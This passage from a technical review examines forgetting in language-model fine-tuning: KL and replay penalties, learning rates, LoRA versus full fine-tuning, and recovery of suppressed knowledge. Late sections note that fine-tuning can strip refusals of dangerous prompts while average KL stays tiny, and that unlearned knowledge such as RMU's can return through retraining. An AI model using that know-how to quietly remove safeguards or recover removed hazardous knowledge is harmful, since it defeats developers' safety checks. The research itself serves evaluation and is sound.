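| EWC with general data | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |

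The KL penalty recovered only 2.0 of the 11.0 points lost on general benchmarks, while EWC recovered 9.3 with the same translation quality as ordinary SFT. Scholz and colleagues explain that the penalty limits drift only on translation inputs, where the model has to change, and does not constrain the model's behaviour on other prompts.

That can't be the whole explanation. The last column covers requests such as a formal tone or a shorter translation, which are very close to the training prompts, and the penalty didn't protect those either. EWC didn't help much on these requests, even when its importance estimates included examples of them.

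The translation results are stronger evidence against the penalty as a remedy than against new-task drift as a predictor of forgetting. The penalty was weak, and in tests on a smaller model, stronger settings produced worse translations than ordinary SFT. The results are also benchmark scores, which don't show how much the penalty reduced drift. Measuring KL on the translation data for EWC and ordinary SFT would be more informative. If the values were similar, new-task KL could not explain why EWC caused so much less forgetting.

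Other tests of the KL penalty had mixed results. Qwen2.5 3B scored 37.2% in mathematics before training on the invented news, and afterwards scored 36.2% with the penalty and 23.9% without it. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 49.9% to 27.6% with the penalty and to 24.5% without it. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that the usual penalty in RL slowed learning without reducing forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that RL usually caused about as little forgetting without a penalty as with one.

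Changing the training target worked better than adding a penalty. Context distillation trains a model to match the predictions it made when given extra text. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, the student predicts a sentence without the earlier part of the document, while a frozen copy of the original model is given that part and predicts the same sentence. Training minimises the KL divergence between the two predictions.

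With Qwen2.5 7B and the invented news, this method reached 44.2% on questions about the news and lost 3.0 points in instruction following. Ordinary fine-tuning at its best low-forgetting learning rate reached 36.3% and lost 4.0 points. The result fits the idea that targets near the model's existing predictions cause less forgetting, but it doesn't show that low KL on the new data caused the smaller loss.

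### KL on the old task

Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that the relevant KL is the one on old tasks, and that new-task KL can replace it only when the two kinds of input are similar. For old tasks they prove a bound:

change in average score ≤ B √(H D / 2).

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the mean forward KL per token on answers that the old model writes to old-task questions. With scores from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a D of 0.0001 nats limits the drop in old-task score to 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats the limit is 100 points, the full range, so the guarantee is useful only for very small drift. A small KL on new-task inputs does not guarantee any limit on the drop.

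However, a large KL on old tasks doesn't necessarily mean forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the science dataset that Shenfeld and colleagues used and measured forward KL on the old benchmarks. The RL model had a larger KL than the SFT model but retained more of its old skills.

RL started from the SFT model instead of the base model, so the comparison is not a clean test of RL against SFT. The RL model's larger KL could be the result of going through both kinds of training. The result also comes from a single model. Still, more drift on the old tasks came with less forgetting in this case.

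### Rival explanations

Lai and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to the questions it learns from. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and weights each answer by

(r − mean reward) / standard deviation,

where r is the answer's reward. If every answer in the group is wrong and gets the same reward, all the weights are zero and the question has no effect on the update. SFT trains on every question, including those far beyond the model's ability. Lai and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty or written-out reasoning explained the retention, and concluded that neither was the main cause.

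Chen and colleagues object that REINFORCE, an older RL method without this normalisation, forgets about as little as GRPO. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, its scores on other tasks rose by 0.6 points with REINFORCE, fell by 0.2 with GRPO and fell by 14.6 with SFT.

This rules out the normalisation as a necessary cause, but not Lai and colleagues' broader idea, because REINFORCE with a reward of 0 for wrong answers also learns nothing from a question that the model always gets wrong. The SFT runs on the base model's own correct answers are a better test of that idea. They excluded every question on which all five samples were wrong, and the models still forgot a lot. Avoiding questions that are too hard is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, at least when the answers are fixed in advance.

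Rojas Nunez and colleagues searched for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that matter for answering chemistry questions. In the base model, they found 297 out of about 576 heads. The RL model's set included about 68% of these, and the SFT model's about 52%. They suggest that RL causes less forgetting because it preserves more of the original circuit (the set of components that together perform a task).

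The difference in overlap between SFT and RL is weaker evidence than it looks. The SFT model's set contained 46% of all heads, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the base model's heads, not far below the observed 52%. The overlap under RL is clearly above the roughly 51% expected by chance, but the circuits are for chemistry, the new task, rather than the old skills that the models kept or lost. Running the search twice on the base model would show how much of the mismatch comes from the search itself, and repeating it on an old benchmark would test the explanation more directly.

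## How much is forgotten for how much is learned

Any method can forget less by learning less, so a forgetting score is hard to interpret without a measure of what the model learned in the same run. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older kind of language model, on several classification tasks in sequence. Forgetting averaged 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and only 0.6 with LoRA. But final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA. Since the LoRA model forgot very little and was still less accurate at the end, it must have learned much less during training.

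### Comparing methods at equal learning

One solution is to train with each method until the model reaches the same held-out loss on the new task, then compare forgetting. The result is simple, but it applies only at the chosen loss, and some methods may never reach that loss.

A Pareto frontier covers the whole range. Each run becomes a point, with learning on one axis and forgetting on the other. A run is on the frontier if no other run does better on one axis without doing worse on the other. An invented example shows why each method needs several learning rates:

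| Method and learning rate | Fall in new-task loss (nats) | Rise in old-text loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A, high | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A, medium | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A, low | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| B, high | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| B, low | 0.34 | 0.05 |

A is the better choice because it can learn more than B while forgetting less. It does so at the medium learning rate compared with B at its high rate, and also when both methods use their low rates. If each method is compared only at the learning rate where it learns most, B learns less and forgets less, so the choice seems to depend on preference.

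Using the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem, because a rate that suits one may be far too low for the other. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) cites an estimate by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In the paper's own test, which taught Qwen2.5 to respond in German, LoRA behaved like full fine-tuning when LoRA's rate was about eight times higher.

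A frontier can also favor a method with more runs, because it has more chances of a lucky one. If researchers pick the best runs by their loss on the old text, they need fresh held-out text for the final figures. The sweep also has to cover the settings that matter for each method. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) varied the learning rate for full fine-tuning and for its own method, which updates a small part of a memory table. For LoRA it varied the rank, the layers and alpha (a multiplier on the update). Alpha acts partly like a learning rate, but a sweep of the learning rate itself would have made the comparison with LoRA more convincing.

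### Forgetting as the price of learning

The strongest early evidence that learning and forgetting are inseparable comes from Kalajdzievski's *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. Kalajdzievski trained Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, for 260 steps each. The new data was either OpenOrca instructions or 100 news articles published after the model's pretraining. Forgetting was again the loss on the base model's top predictions for Wikipedia text. After the first 50 steps, it closely followed a straight line:

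forgetting = s − c × fine-tuning loss.

| New data | Slope (−c) | Intercept (s) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | −1.73 | 2.05 | 0.945 |
| News | −1.06 | 3.13 | 0.974 |

Each fall of 0.1 nats in fine-tuning loss therefore came with about 0.17 nats of forgetting on OpenOrca and 0.11 on the news. The rank made little difference to the line and mainly affected how far along it a run got.

Kalajdzievski also fitted forgetting as a power law in the number of trained parameters P and the number of steps N:

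forgetting = k − C [ (a/P)^α + (b/N)^β ]^ρ.

The other letters are constants fitted to each dataset. With the constants fitted to OpenOrca, raising the rank from 8 to 256 increases the number of trained parameters from about 20 million to 640 million, but adds only about 0.04 nats of forgetting at 260 steps. At rank 8, quadrupling the steps from 65 to 260 adds about 0.12 nats.

Kalajdzievski concludes that with conventional fine-tuning, neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters avoids forgetting, because both only move the model back along the line, where it has forgotten less but also learned less. The high R² values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Learning and forgetting both grow steadily during a run, and successive checkpoints are nearly the same model, so a close fit is easy to get.

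The line also fit other fine-tuning methods poorly. Kalajdzievski tested it on OpenOrca with full fine-tuning, larger LoRA ranks, LoRA on the attention layers alone, training only the top three layers, and IA3, which rescales internal activations. R² fell to 0.185. The line underestimated forgetting for IA3 and top-three-layer training, so two methods can reach the same fine-tuning loss and forget different amounts. The power law fit better, with an R² of 0.871.

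None of these methods clearly beat the line, which somewhat supports Kalajdzievski's pessimism. But the experiments used only one model, and the training objective did nothing to preserve its old predictions.

### The learning rate changes the price

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that how much a model forgets depends on the learning rate, not only on how far the fine-tuning loss has fallen. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, using a range of learning rates. At the same training loss, models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

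Their explanation is that a step moves the model's internal representations away from the base model's roughly in proportion to the step's size, but the reduction in loss has diminishing returns as steps get larger. Suppose a step of size η lowers the loss by 2η − η² units and moves the representations by η. At η = 1, lowering the loss by 3 units takes three steps, which move the representations by 3 in total. At η = 0.5, each step lowers the loss by 0.75, so the same reduction takes four steps but moves the representations by only 2 in total.

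Rofin and colleagues matched the models on training loss, which measures how well they fit the training conversations but not how well they handle new ones, so the comparison doesn't quite hold learning equal.

Marek and colleagues found the same effect with a different test. They pretrained models with 6 million parameters to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. Lower learning rates during fine-tuning reduced forgetting, with diminishing returns. Below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

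### Replay and the KL penalty

A more direct way to prevent forgetting is to put the old predictions into the training objective. Marek and colleagues use

total loss = new-task loss + λ × replay loss.

The replay loss is computed on a separate batch of old text, and λ sets its weight. It can be ordinary next-token loss on that text or the forward KL from a frozen copy of the base model. The old text can be real pretraining data or samples the base model generates. The KL penalty in the translation experiment described earlier applied only to the new task's data.

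Their main comparison used a model with 205 million parameters, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text. They fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text for several epochs, until the validation loss began to rise. The learning rate was 0.00001 for every method, and λ was 10. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot some of the web text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the old text was real or self-generated, and next-token loss on the same text led to only slightly more.

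The result is a good counterexample to the idea that a given amount of learning always causes the same amount of forgetting. It also makes sense in theory, since mathematical text and web text are different inputs, and a large enough network can change its predictions on one without changing them on the other. Replay also removes much of the need for a low learning rate. When Marek and colleagues mixed old and new text in each batch, their small models could train at a high rate, reach the target loss much sooner and still forget little.

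They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. In place of Llama's own pretraining data, they tried the public pretraining data of OLMo 3, another model family, and samples that Llama generated from its document-opening marker. They measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on MMLU and two other tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Training with next-token loss on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than using no replay.

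The two losses have different gradients when the model is still identical to the base model. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but in the substitute text they occur 90% and 10% of the time. The gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the logits is the model's distribution minus the text's, or (−0.3, 0.3). Training therefore pushes the model towards the OLMo text even before the Verilog has changed the model. The gradient of the KL penalty is the model's distribution minus the base model's, which is zero until the model starts to drift. Marek and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that next-token loss made the model learn another new distribution.

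Next-token loss on text the model generates itself adds only noise to the gradient. In the example, the sampled token gives a gradient of (−0.4, 0.4) with probability 0.6 and (0.6, −0.6) with probability 0.4, which averages to zero.

The three benchmarks don't test whether the model still follows instructions or refuses harmful requests. Text that resembles pretraining data may do little to protect these behaviours, which the model learned in post-training, so the Verilog result shows only that the penalty preserves knowledge.

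Penalties on the weights can hinder learning more obviously. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes to LoRA weights according to how much those weights matter for the old data, as EWC does. This preserved roughly four percentage points more of the old performance than plain LoRA, but stronger penalties slowed or reduced learning. A weight penalty restricts the model on every input, including those from the new task, while a KL penalty on old text restricts only its predictions on that text.

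### What one percent of old data does

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* measures how much replay is enough. Bethune and colleagues pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 domains of the Pile. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining data in the mixture from 0 to 5%, for 1,500 runs in all. They measured each model at the point where its validation loss on the new domain was lowest. The loss on pretraining text closely followed

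L_after = L_before + A D^β / ((1 + Bp) N)^α + E,

where D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of model parameters, p is the share of pretraining data, and the other letters are constants for each domain. Forgetting grows with more new data and shrinks with a larger model. Mixing in old data acts like making the model larger by a factor of 1 + Bp. For mathematics problems B is about 9,000, so a share of 1% has the same predicted effect as a model about 92 times larger.

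The table shows how much the formula predicts pretraining loss will rise after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens. The published constants are rounded, so the values are approximate.

| New domain | 41 million parameters: no replay, 1% replay (nats) | 1.27 billion parameters: no replay, 1% replay (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.82, 0.12 | 0.20, 0.06 |
| Academic papers | 0.68, 0.22 | 0.11, 0.07 |
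| Wikipedia | 0.17, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.06 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a mix containing 1% pretraining data prevents forgetting. This is nearly true for the larger model, but for the small model fine-tuned on academic papers, about a third of the rise in pretraining loss remains. The share of pretraining data had little effect on the new domain's loss, and when there was little new data, including pretraining data sometimes lowered that loss.

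The constant E, about 0.05 or 0.06 nats in every domain, is the part of the rise that replay can't remove. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining. Further training at that rate undoes some of the benefit of the final learning-rate decay, even on pure pretraining data, so this part of the rise doesn't really come from learning the new domain.

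A formula fitted only to runs with models of up to 334 million parameters and at most 3 million new tokens predicted the loss of the larger runs with an average error of 0.83%. That is a percentage of the total loss, so at a loss of 3 nats the error is 0.025 nats, about half of the 0.05 nats by which the largest model's predicted rise on academic papers exceeds E. The formula also can't separate the effects of model size and pretraining length, because every model was pretrained on 100 tokens per parameter.

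### Models close to capacity

Replay works only if the model can store both the old and the new text. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters could hold at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained two models of that size on a mix of English and Spanish, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion tokens). Then they fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text.

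The model with shorter pretraining improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The model with longer pretraining could not, and λ controlled its tradeoff between the two languages. In a wider sweep, a strong penalty prevented small or heavily trained models from reaching the target Spanish loss within 100 epochs. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, had already found that longer pretraining can make a released model worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks and up to 3% worse at following instructions.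 They saw no such reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That fits the capacity explanation, since 3 trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter for the smaller model and 430 for the larger.

However, capacity can't be the whole explanation. When Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of smaller models, the damage also grew with the length of pretraining. Noise contains nothing to learn, so the damage grew because longer pretraining had made the weights more sensitive to changes, not because new knowledge was competing with old knowledge for space.

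Rofin and colleagues attribute this fragility to the decay of the learning rate in pretraining. A lower rate lets the optimizer settle in sharper regions, where the loss curves more steeply, so a weight change of the same size does more damage. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring the resulting KL divergence. In SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the rate constant for most of pretraining, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. Forgetting in SmolLM3 jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, forgetting should have increased more gradually. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, though, that this evidence is only correlational.

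Results from Marek and colleagues' 6-million-parameter models support the sharpness explanation. A higher learning rate in pretraining led to less forgetting in models with the same size and the same loss on English. But sharpness does not easily explain why a strong penalty kept the most heavily trained models from learning Spanish at all. Sharpness and capacity probably both matter. The capacity explanation also uses model size and pretraining length as stand-ins, because nobody measured how much information the models had stored.

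Most of these capacity experiments used very small models. A developer who fine-tunes a small model that was pretrained for a very long time has the most reason to expect a real trade-off.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

LoRA is the hardest case to judge because its reputation comes from a comparison in which the methods learned different amounts. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, using either continued pretraining or instruction tuning. They measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science. The table shows LoRA at rank 256, the highest they used in these experiments. The new-task scores are each method's best, and the general scores come from late in training.

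| Training | New task: full, LoRA (%) | General tests: full, LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3, 22.4 | 54.5, 61.7 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3, 20.3 | 61.3, 61.6 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2, 63.4 | 55.9, 56.7 |

Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning on code and forgot much less, although at rank 256 it learned as much from code instructions and still forgot less. On mathematics, LoRA forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, and in continued pretraining it learned far less. Over the whole course of training, LoRA tended to offer the better trade-off on code and full fine-tuning on mathematics. LoRA usually leaves the output embeddings frozen, which may reduce forgetting by preventing the drift of absent tokens described earlier.

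They had tried many learning rates but, for each method, kept only the one at which it learned most. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, repeated the instruction experiment in mathematics and kept the results at the other rates too. When each method used its best rate for learning, LoRA again learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. At lower rates, full fine-tuning learned more and forgot less than LoRA. In GPT-2 small, which has about 123 million parameters, at least one full fine-tuning run learned more and forgot less than every LoRA run, and LoRA came closer to full fine-tuning at higher ranks.

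This advantage depended on the optimizer. Full fine-tuning did best with the optimizer that had pretrained the model, and plain SGD caused significantly more forgetting for the same learning. Liu and colleagues also don't settle the question for code, because they list LoRA learning rates only for mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning better.

The choice of learning rate can also put LoRA at a disadvantage. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters, choosing each learning rate by performance on the new task. LoRA forgot least in nine of 12 settings. But in one of the other three, LoRA's chosen rate was unusually high, and LoRA forgot more than any other method.

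LoRA and full fine-tuning can forget about the same amount when they learn about the same amount. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B new knowledge and counted the questions it learned and forgot on four benchmarks. In total, the model learned 549 and forgot 703 with full fine-tuning, and learned 551 and forgot 705 with LoRA. This result covers only one model, trained with SGD at a single learning rate, but claims about forgetting need comparisons like this, where the amount learned is matched.

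Contrary to LoRA's reputation, Marek and colleagues found that it learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more in their model with 205 million parameters. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for both methods. By the tenfold rule, that is as low for LoRA as 0.000001 would be for full fine-tuning. Such a low rate could explain why LoRA learned less, especially if a small fluctuation in validation loss ended the run early. It doesn't explain the extra forgetting well, because lower rates reduced forgetting in their other experiments. Testing a range of LoRA rates on the same model would show whether the result holds at rates that suit LoRA.

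The shape of LoRA's weight changes is another possible cause. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) broke weight matrices down into singular vectors, the directions along which a matrix acts, each with a strength. LoRA often added strong directions, which they call intruder dimensions, that were unlike any in the original matrix. Full fine-tuning almost never added them, and they became rarer at very high LoRA ranks.

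When LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same accuracy on six classification tasks, LoRA still forgot less. But with some combinations of learning rate and alpha, LoRA forgot more, even though its accuracy on the new task was nearly the same. Within each combination, the models that generalised best had the fewest intruder dimensions.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then weakened the intruder dimensions after training. Loss on pretraining text fell considerably, while accuracy on the new task hardly changed. Much of the forgetting in those models was therefore unnecessary for learning the new task.

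## Whether a rise in loss means a lost ability

Loss on old text can rise because fine-tuning erased knowledge from the weights, or because the knowledge is still there but no longer appears in the model's output. It can also rise when only the model's style or confidence has changed, which can be harmless.

Suppose a test text asks for the capital of Australia and continues with "Canberra". The table gives invented probabilities for the next token, where "I" begins the reply "I don't know" and "Answer" begins "Answer: Canberra".

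| Model | Canberra | Sydney | I | Answer | NLL rise (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fact erased | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.25 | 2.77 |
| Fact suppressed | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 4.25 | 2.77 |
| New answer format | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 4.25 | 2.77 |
| Less confident | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

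Erasing the fact, suppressing it and changing the format produce exactly the same NLL rise and KL. To tell them apart, a researcher could add "Answer:" to the end of the prompt and check the next token again. The model with the new format then gives Canberra, and the model that suppresses the fact may well too, but the model that has lost it still gives Sydney. The less confident model still has Canberra as its most likely answer, and a temperature of about 0.36 would restore its original probabilities.

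### Changes of format

Narrow fine-tuning can make a model answer unrelated questions in the format of its training task. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) trained mT5, a multilingual model, on a task with true-or-false answers. After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to unrelated trivia questions were "True" or "False". We can tell almost nothing from those answers about how much trivia the model still knew.

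*InstructReplay* (2026) found a milder version in three instruction-tuned models after training on 9,600 question–answer pairs from two domains. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the share of answers that an automatic parser could not read rose from 6% to 45%. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose replies became shortest also tended to lose the most accuracy at following instructions (rank correlation 0.77). The paper suggests that short training answers make the model terse everywhere, while knowledge measured by likelihood declines far less.

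Format is rarely the only cause, though. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compared seven pairs of coding models before and after fine-tuning. The share of working answers fell from 52.4% to 43.1%. Of the answers that stopped working, 47.2% had format or parsing errors, such as extra tags around the code, and 52.8% had real mistakes in the program.

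### What a small KL guarantees

A small KL does limit how much a model's behaviour can change. Take any yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model refuses a request. Pinsker's inequality gives

|P(outcome) − P0(outcome)| ≤ √(KL / 2),

where P0 and P are the probabilities of the outcome under the base and fine-tuned models. The KL must cover all the output that the outcome depends on, and either direction will do. At 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01, or 0.1. If the base model gets a set of one-token questions right 64% of the time, a fine-tuned model with a mean KL of 0.02 nats on those questions must get at least 54% right.

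As answers get longer, the limit soon becomes too loose to guarantee anything, as does Luo, Wang and colleagues' bound on old-task scores. At 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a KL of 10 nats, which puts the limit on the change in any probability at 2.24, although no probability can change by more than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a limit of √(1 − exp(−KL)), but this is still 0.99998 at 10 nats.

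The guarantee also covers only average behavior on the inputs where the researcher measured KL. Suppose one prompt in 250 asks for something dangerous, and fine-tuning cuts refusals of those prompts from 99% to 1% without changing anything else. KL is then 4.5 nats on the dangerous prompts but only 0.018 on average. The inequality still holds because the overall refusal rate has changed by 0.4 percentage points.

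The NLL rise on human-written text has no such limit. As earlier examples showed, the mean NLL can stay the same while the model's most likely token switches, and a single token's NLL can rise by more than 10 nats with no noticeable change in what the model writes.

By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL rules out a large change in behaviour. But a large KL doesn't show that the model has lost an ability, because a new answer format can also raise it, as in the Canberra example.

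### Forgetting that reverses

If a model regains an ability without being given the missing information again, fine-tuning cannot have erased that ability. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan reported in 2024 that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named this kind of forgetting in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* and tested it with invented biographies. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 people, then on answering questions about them, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

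Zheng and colleagues checked whether the facts were gone by training the damaged model for one epoch on half of the old questions and testing it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model at step 150 and to 96% for the model at the end of training. Facts about one invented person reveal very little about another, so the retraining is unlikely to have taught the model the missing answers. They conclude that the model had mostly lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question.

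Preventing the loss was harder than reversing it. When the model trained on new tasks without old data, freezing its lowest layers raised accuracy from 11% to 44%, compared with at most 22% for the other methods tested.

Palit and colleagues found that a model can partly recover forgotten facts without retraining on them. They pretrained a small transformer on two sets of invented people, A and B, whose attributes came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose attributes came from B's list. Recall of facts about A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

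They explain this with a simple memory model, in which each fact has a key that represents the question:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e.

Here μ is a direction that all the keys share, e is a random direction specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Learning a new fact also moves the model's internal state for an old fact, in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is about α. When all the new answers come from one list, the errors on the new facts push in a common direction. Every old state therefore moves by approximately

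−α × (average gradient of the loss on the new facts),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the internal state.

An invented example shows how such a shift can hide a fact. Suppose the correct answer, which is on A's list, has a logit of 5, the next best answer on that list has 2, and the best answer on B's list has 1. Adding 6 to the logit of every answer on B's list raises the NLL of the correct answer from 0.07 to 2.13 nats and makes the model give an answer from B's list instead. The correct answer's logit is still 3 higher than any other on A's list, and subtracting the shift would make the model give the correct answer again.

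The shift shrinks later because transformers normalize their internal state, which holds its overall size fixed. A large shared component therefore makes the component that identifies each fact smaller. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared component interferes, and training reduces it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact build up and cause the slow decline.

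In the small transformer, subtracting the average change in logits for each type of question eliminated the collapse. Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of old facts it had known. Recall recovered by itself when the new facts were random attributes of invented people, but not when they were the manufacturers of real products. A product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared component of the logit change stayed useful and training created no pressure to reduce it.

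Subtracting the strongest single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is good causal evidence that the facts were still in the model. But the experiment covers only one pretrained model, and Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways.

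A shared shift may explain less of the forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning. Yang's fixed biases and Han and colleagues' removal of the shared drift in output embeddings both recovered little. Unlike these two corrections, Palit and colleagues' acted on weights throughout the network, so the results are compatible. But Palit and colleagues also chose new facts whose answers differed from the old ones, which makes a shared shift more likely.

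### Fast suppression and slow drift

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured when a model stops producing something and when it stops understanding it. They used an artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into a pair of symbols, and four levels of expansion produce 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansion rules. A transformer with 12.6 million parameters learned the full grammar, then was trained further on sequences that used only three of the six rules.

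They tracked the change with three kinds of measurement:

- **Generation:** the share of rules in the model's own sequences that are deleted rules, meaning those missing from the new data.
- **Representation:** how similar the model's internal state stays when a deleted rule replaces an equivalent kept rule in the input.
- **Prediction:** the loss on the last token of test sequences that use kept rules, deleted rules or a mixture.

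The share of deleted rules in generated sequences quickly fell from one half to almost zero. The internal states stayed nearly the same for orders of magnitude more steps before they began to separate. The losses showed the same delay:

| Test sequences | Loss early in fine-tuning | Loss much later |
|---|---|---|
| Kept rules throughout | Falls | Stays low |
| Deleted rules throughout | Rises | Keeps rising |
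| Deleted rules in the context, kept rules leading to the last token | Falls | Rises |

The usual held-out loss on old text resembles the second row, where the loss rises as soon as the model stops predicting text that follows the old rules. The third row tests whether the model can still use old material that it no longer writes. A developer could build a similar test by following a passage of old text with a continuation in the style of the new data.

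The two kinds of forgetting also depended differently on the learning rate η. With Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly η. If the steps all go in the same direction, the weight moves by about ηt after t steps. If their directions are random, many steps cancel and the weight moves by about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Suppression followed the first pattern and the change in internal states followed the second, which suggests that accumulated noise causes the slow loss.

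If this holds for larger models, cutting the learning rate to a tenth would make suppression take ten times as many steps and make the slow loss take a hundred times as many. A developer who stops once the model has learned the new behaviour would do less lasting damage at the lower rate. This fits the earlier finding that lower learning rates cause less forgetting for the same amount of learning.

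A second test supports the role of noise. Luo, Lee and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The model then suppressed the deleted rules no further, but its internal states deteriorated just as before. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the deterioration.

They repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model pretrained on documents that switched at random between English and French. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal states for French sentences changed only after step 100. The first 100 steps cover about 3.3 million tokens, or 0.1% of the pretraining data, so the slower kind of forgetting can begin within an ordinary fine-tuning run.

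The evidence is weaker for larger models. When Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were fine-tuned to use a single code format, the two timescales separated only in some cases. The experiments also mostly train models to produce a narrower range of outputs, whereas much fine-tuning adds new material.

### Relearning and the risk of teaching afresh

Whether researchers classify an ability as erased depends on how they try to recover it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls an ability concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and erased otherwise. By this rule, the unlearning method RMU erases knowledge. RMU is designed to remove chosen knowledge by disturbing the model's internal states on harmful topics.

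The prompting rule can miss knowledge the model still has. In the artificial grammar, a context full of deleted rules did not make the fine-tuned model write them again, even though its internal states for those rules were intact. Further training can uncover more of this knowledge, but it may also reteach the ability.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to avoid this problem:

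1. Choose facts that the model knows and that cannot be guessed from one another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on some of the facts.
4. Test it on the others.

Any answers that return in step 4 must come from the weights, because the retraining did not include them. The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 questions and testing on a separate 157. They divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% for every unlearning method they tested, including RMU.

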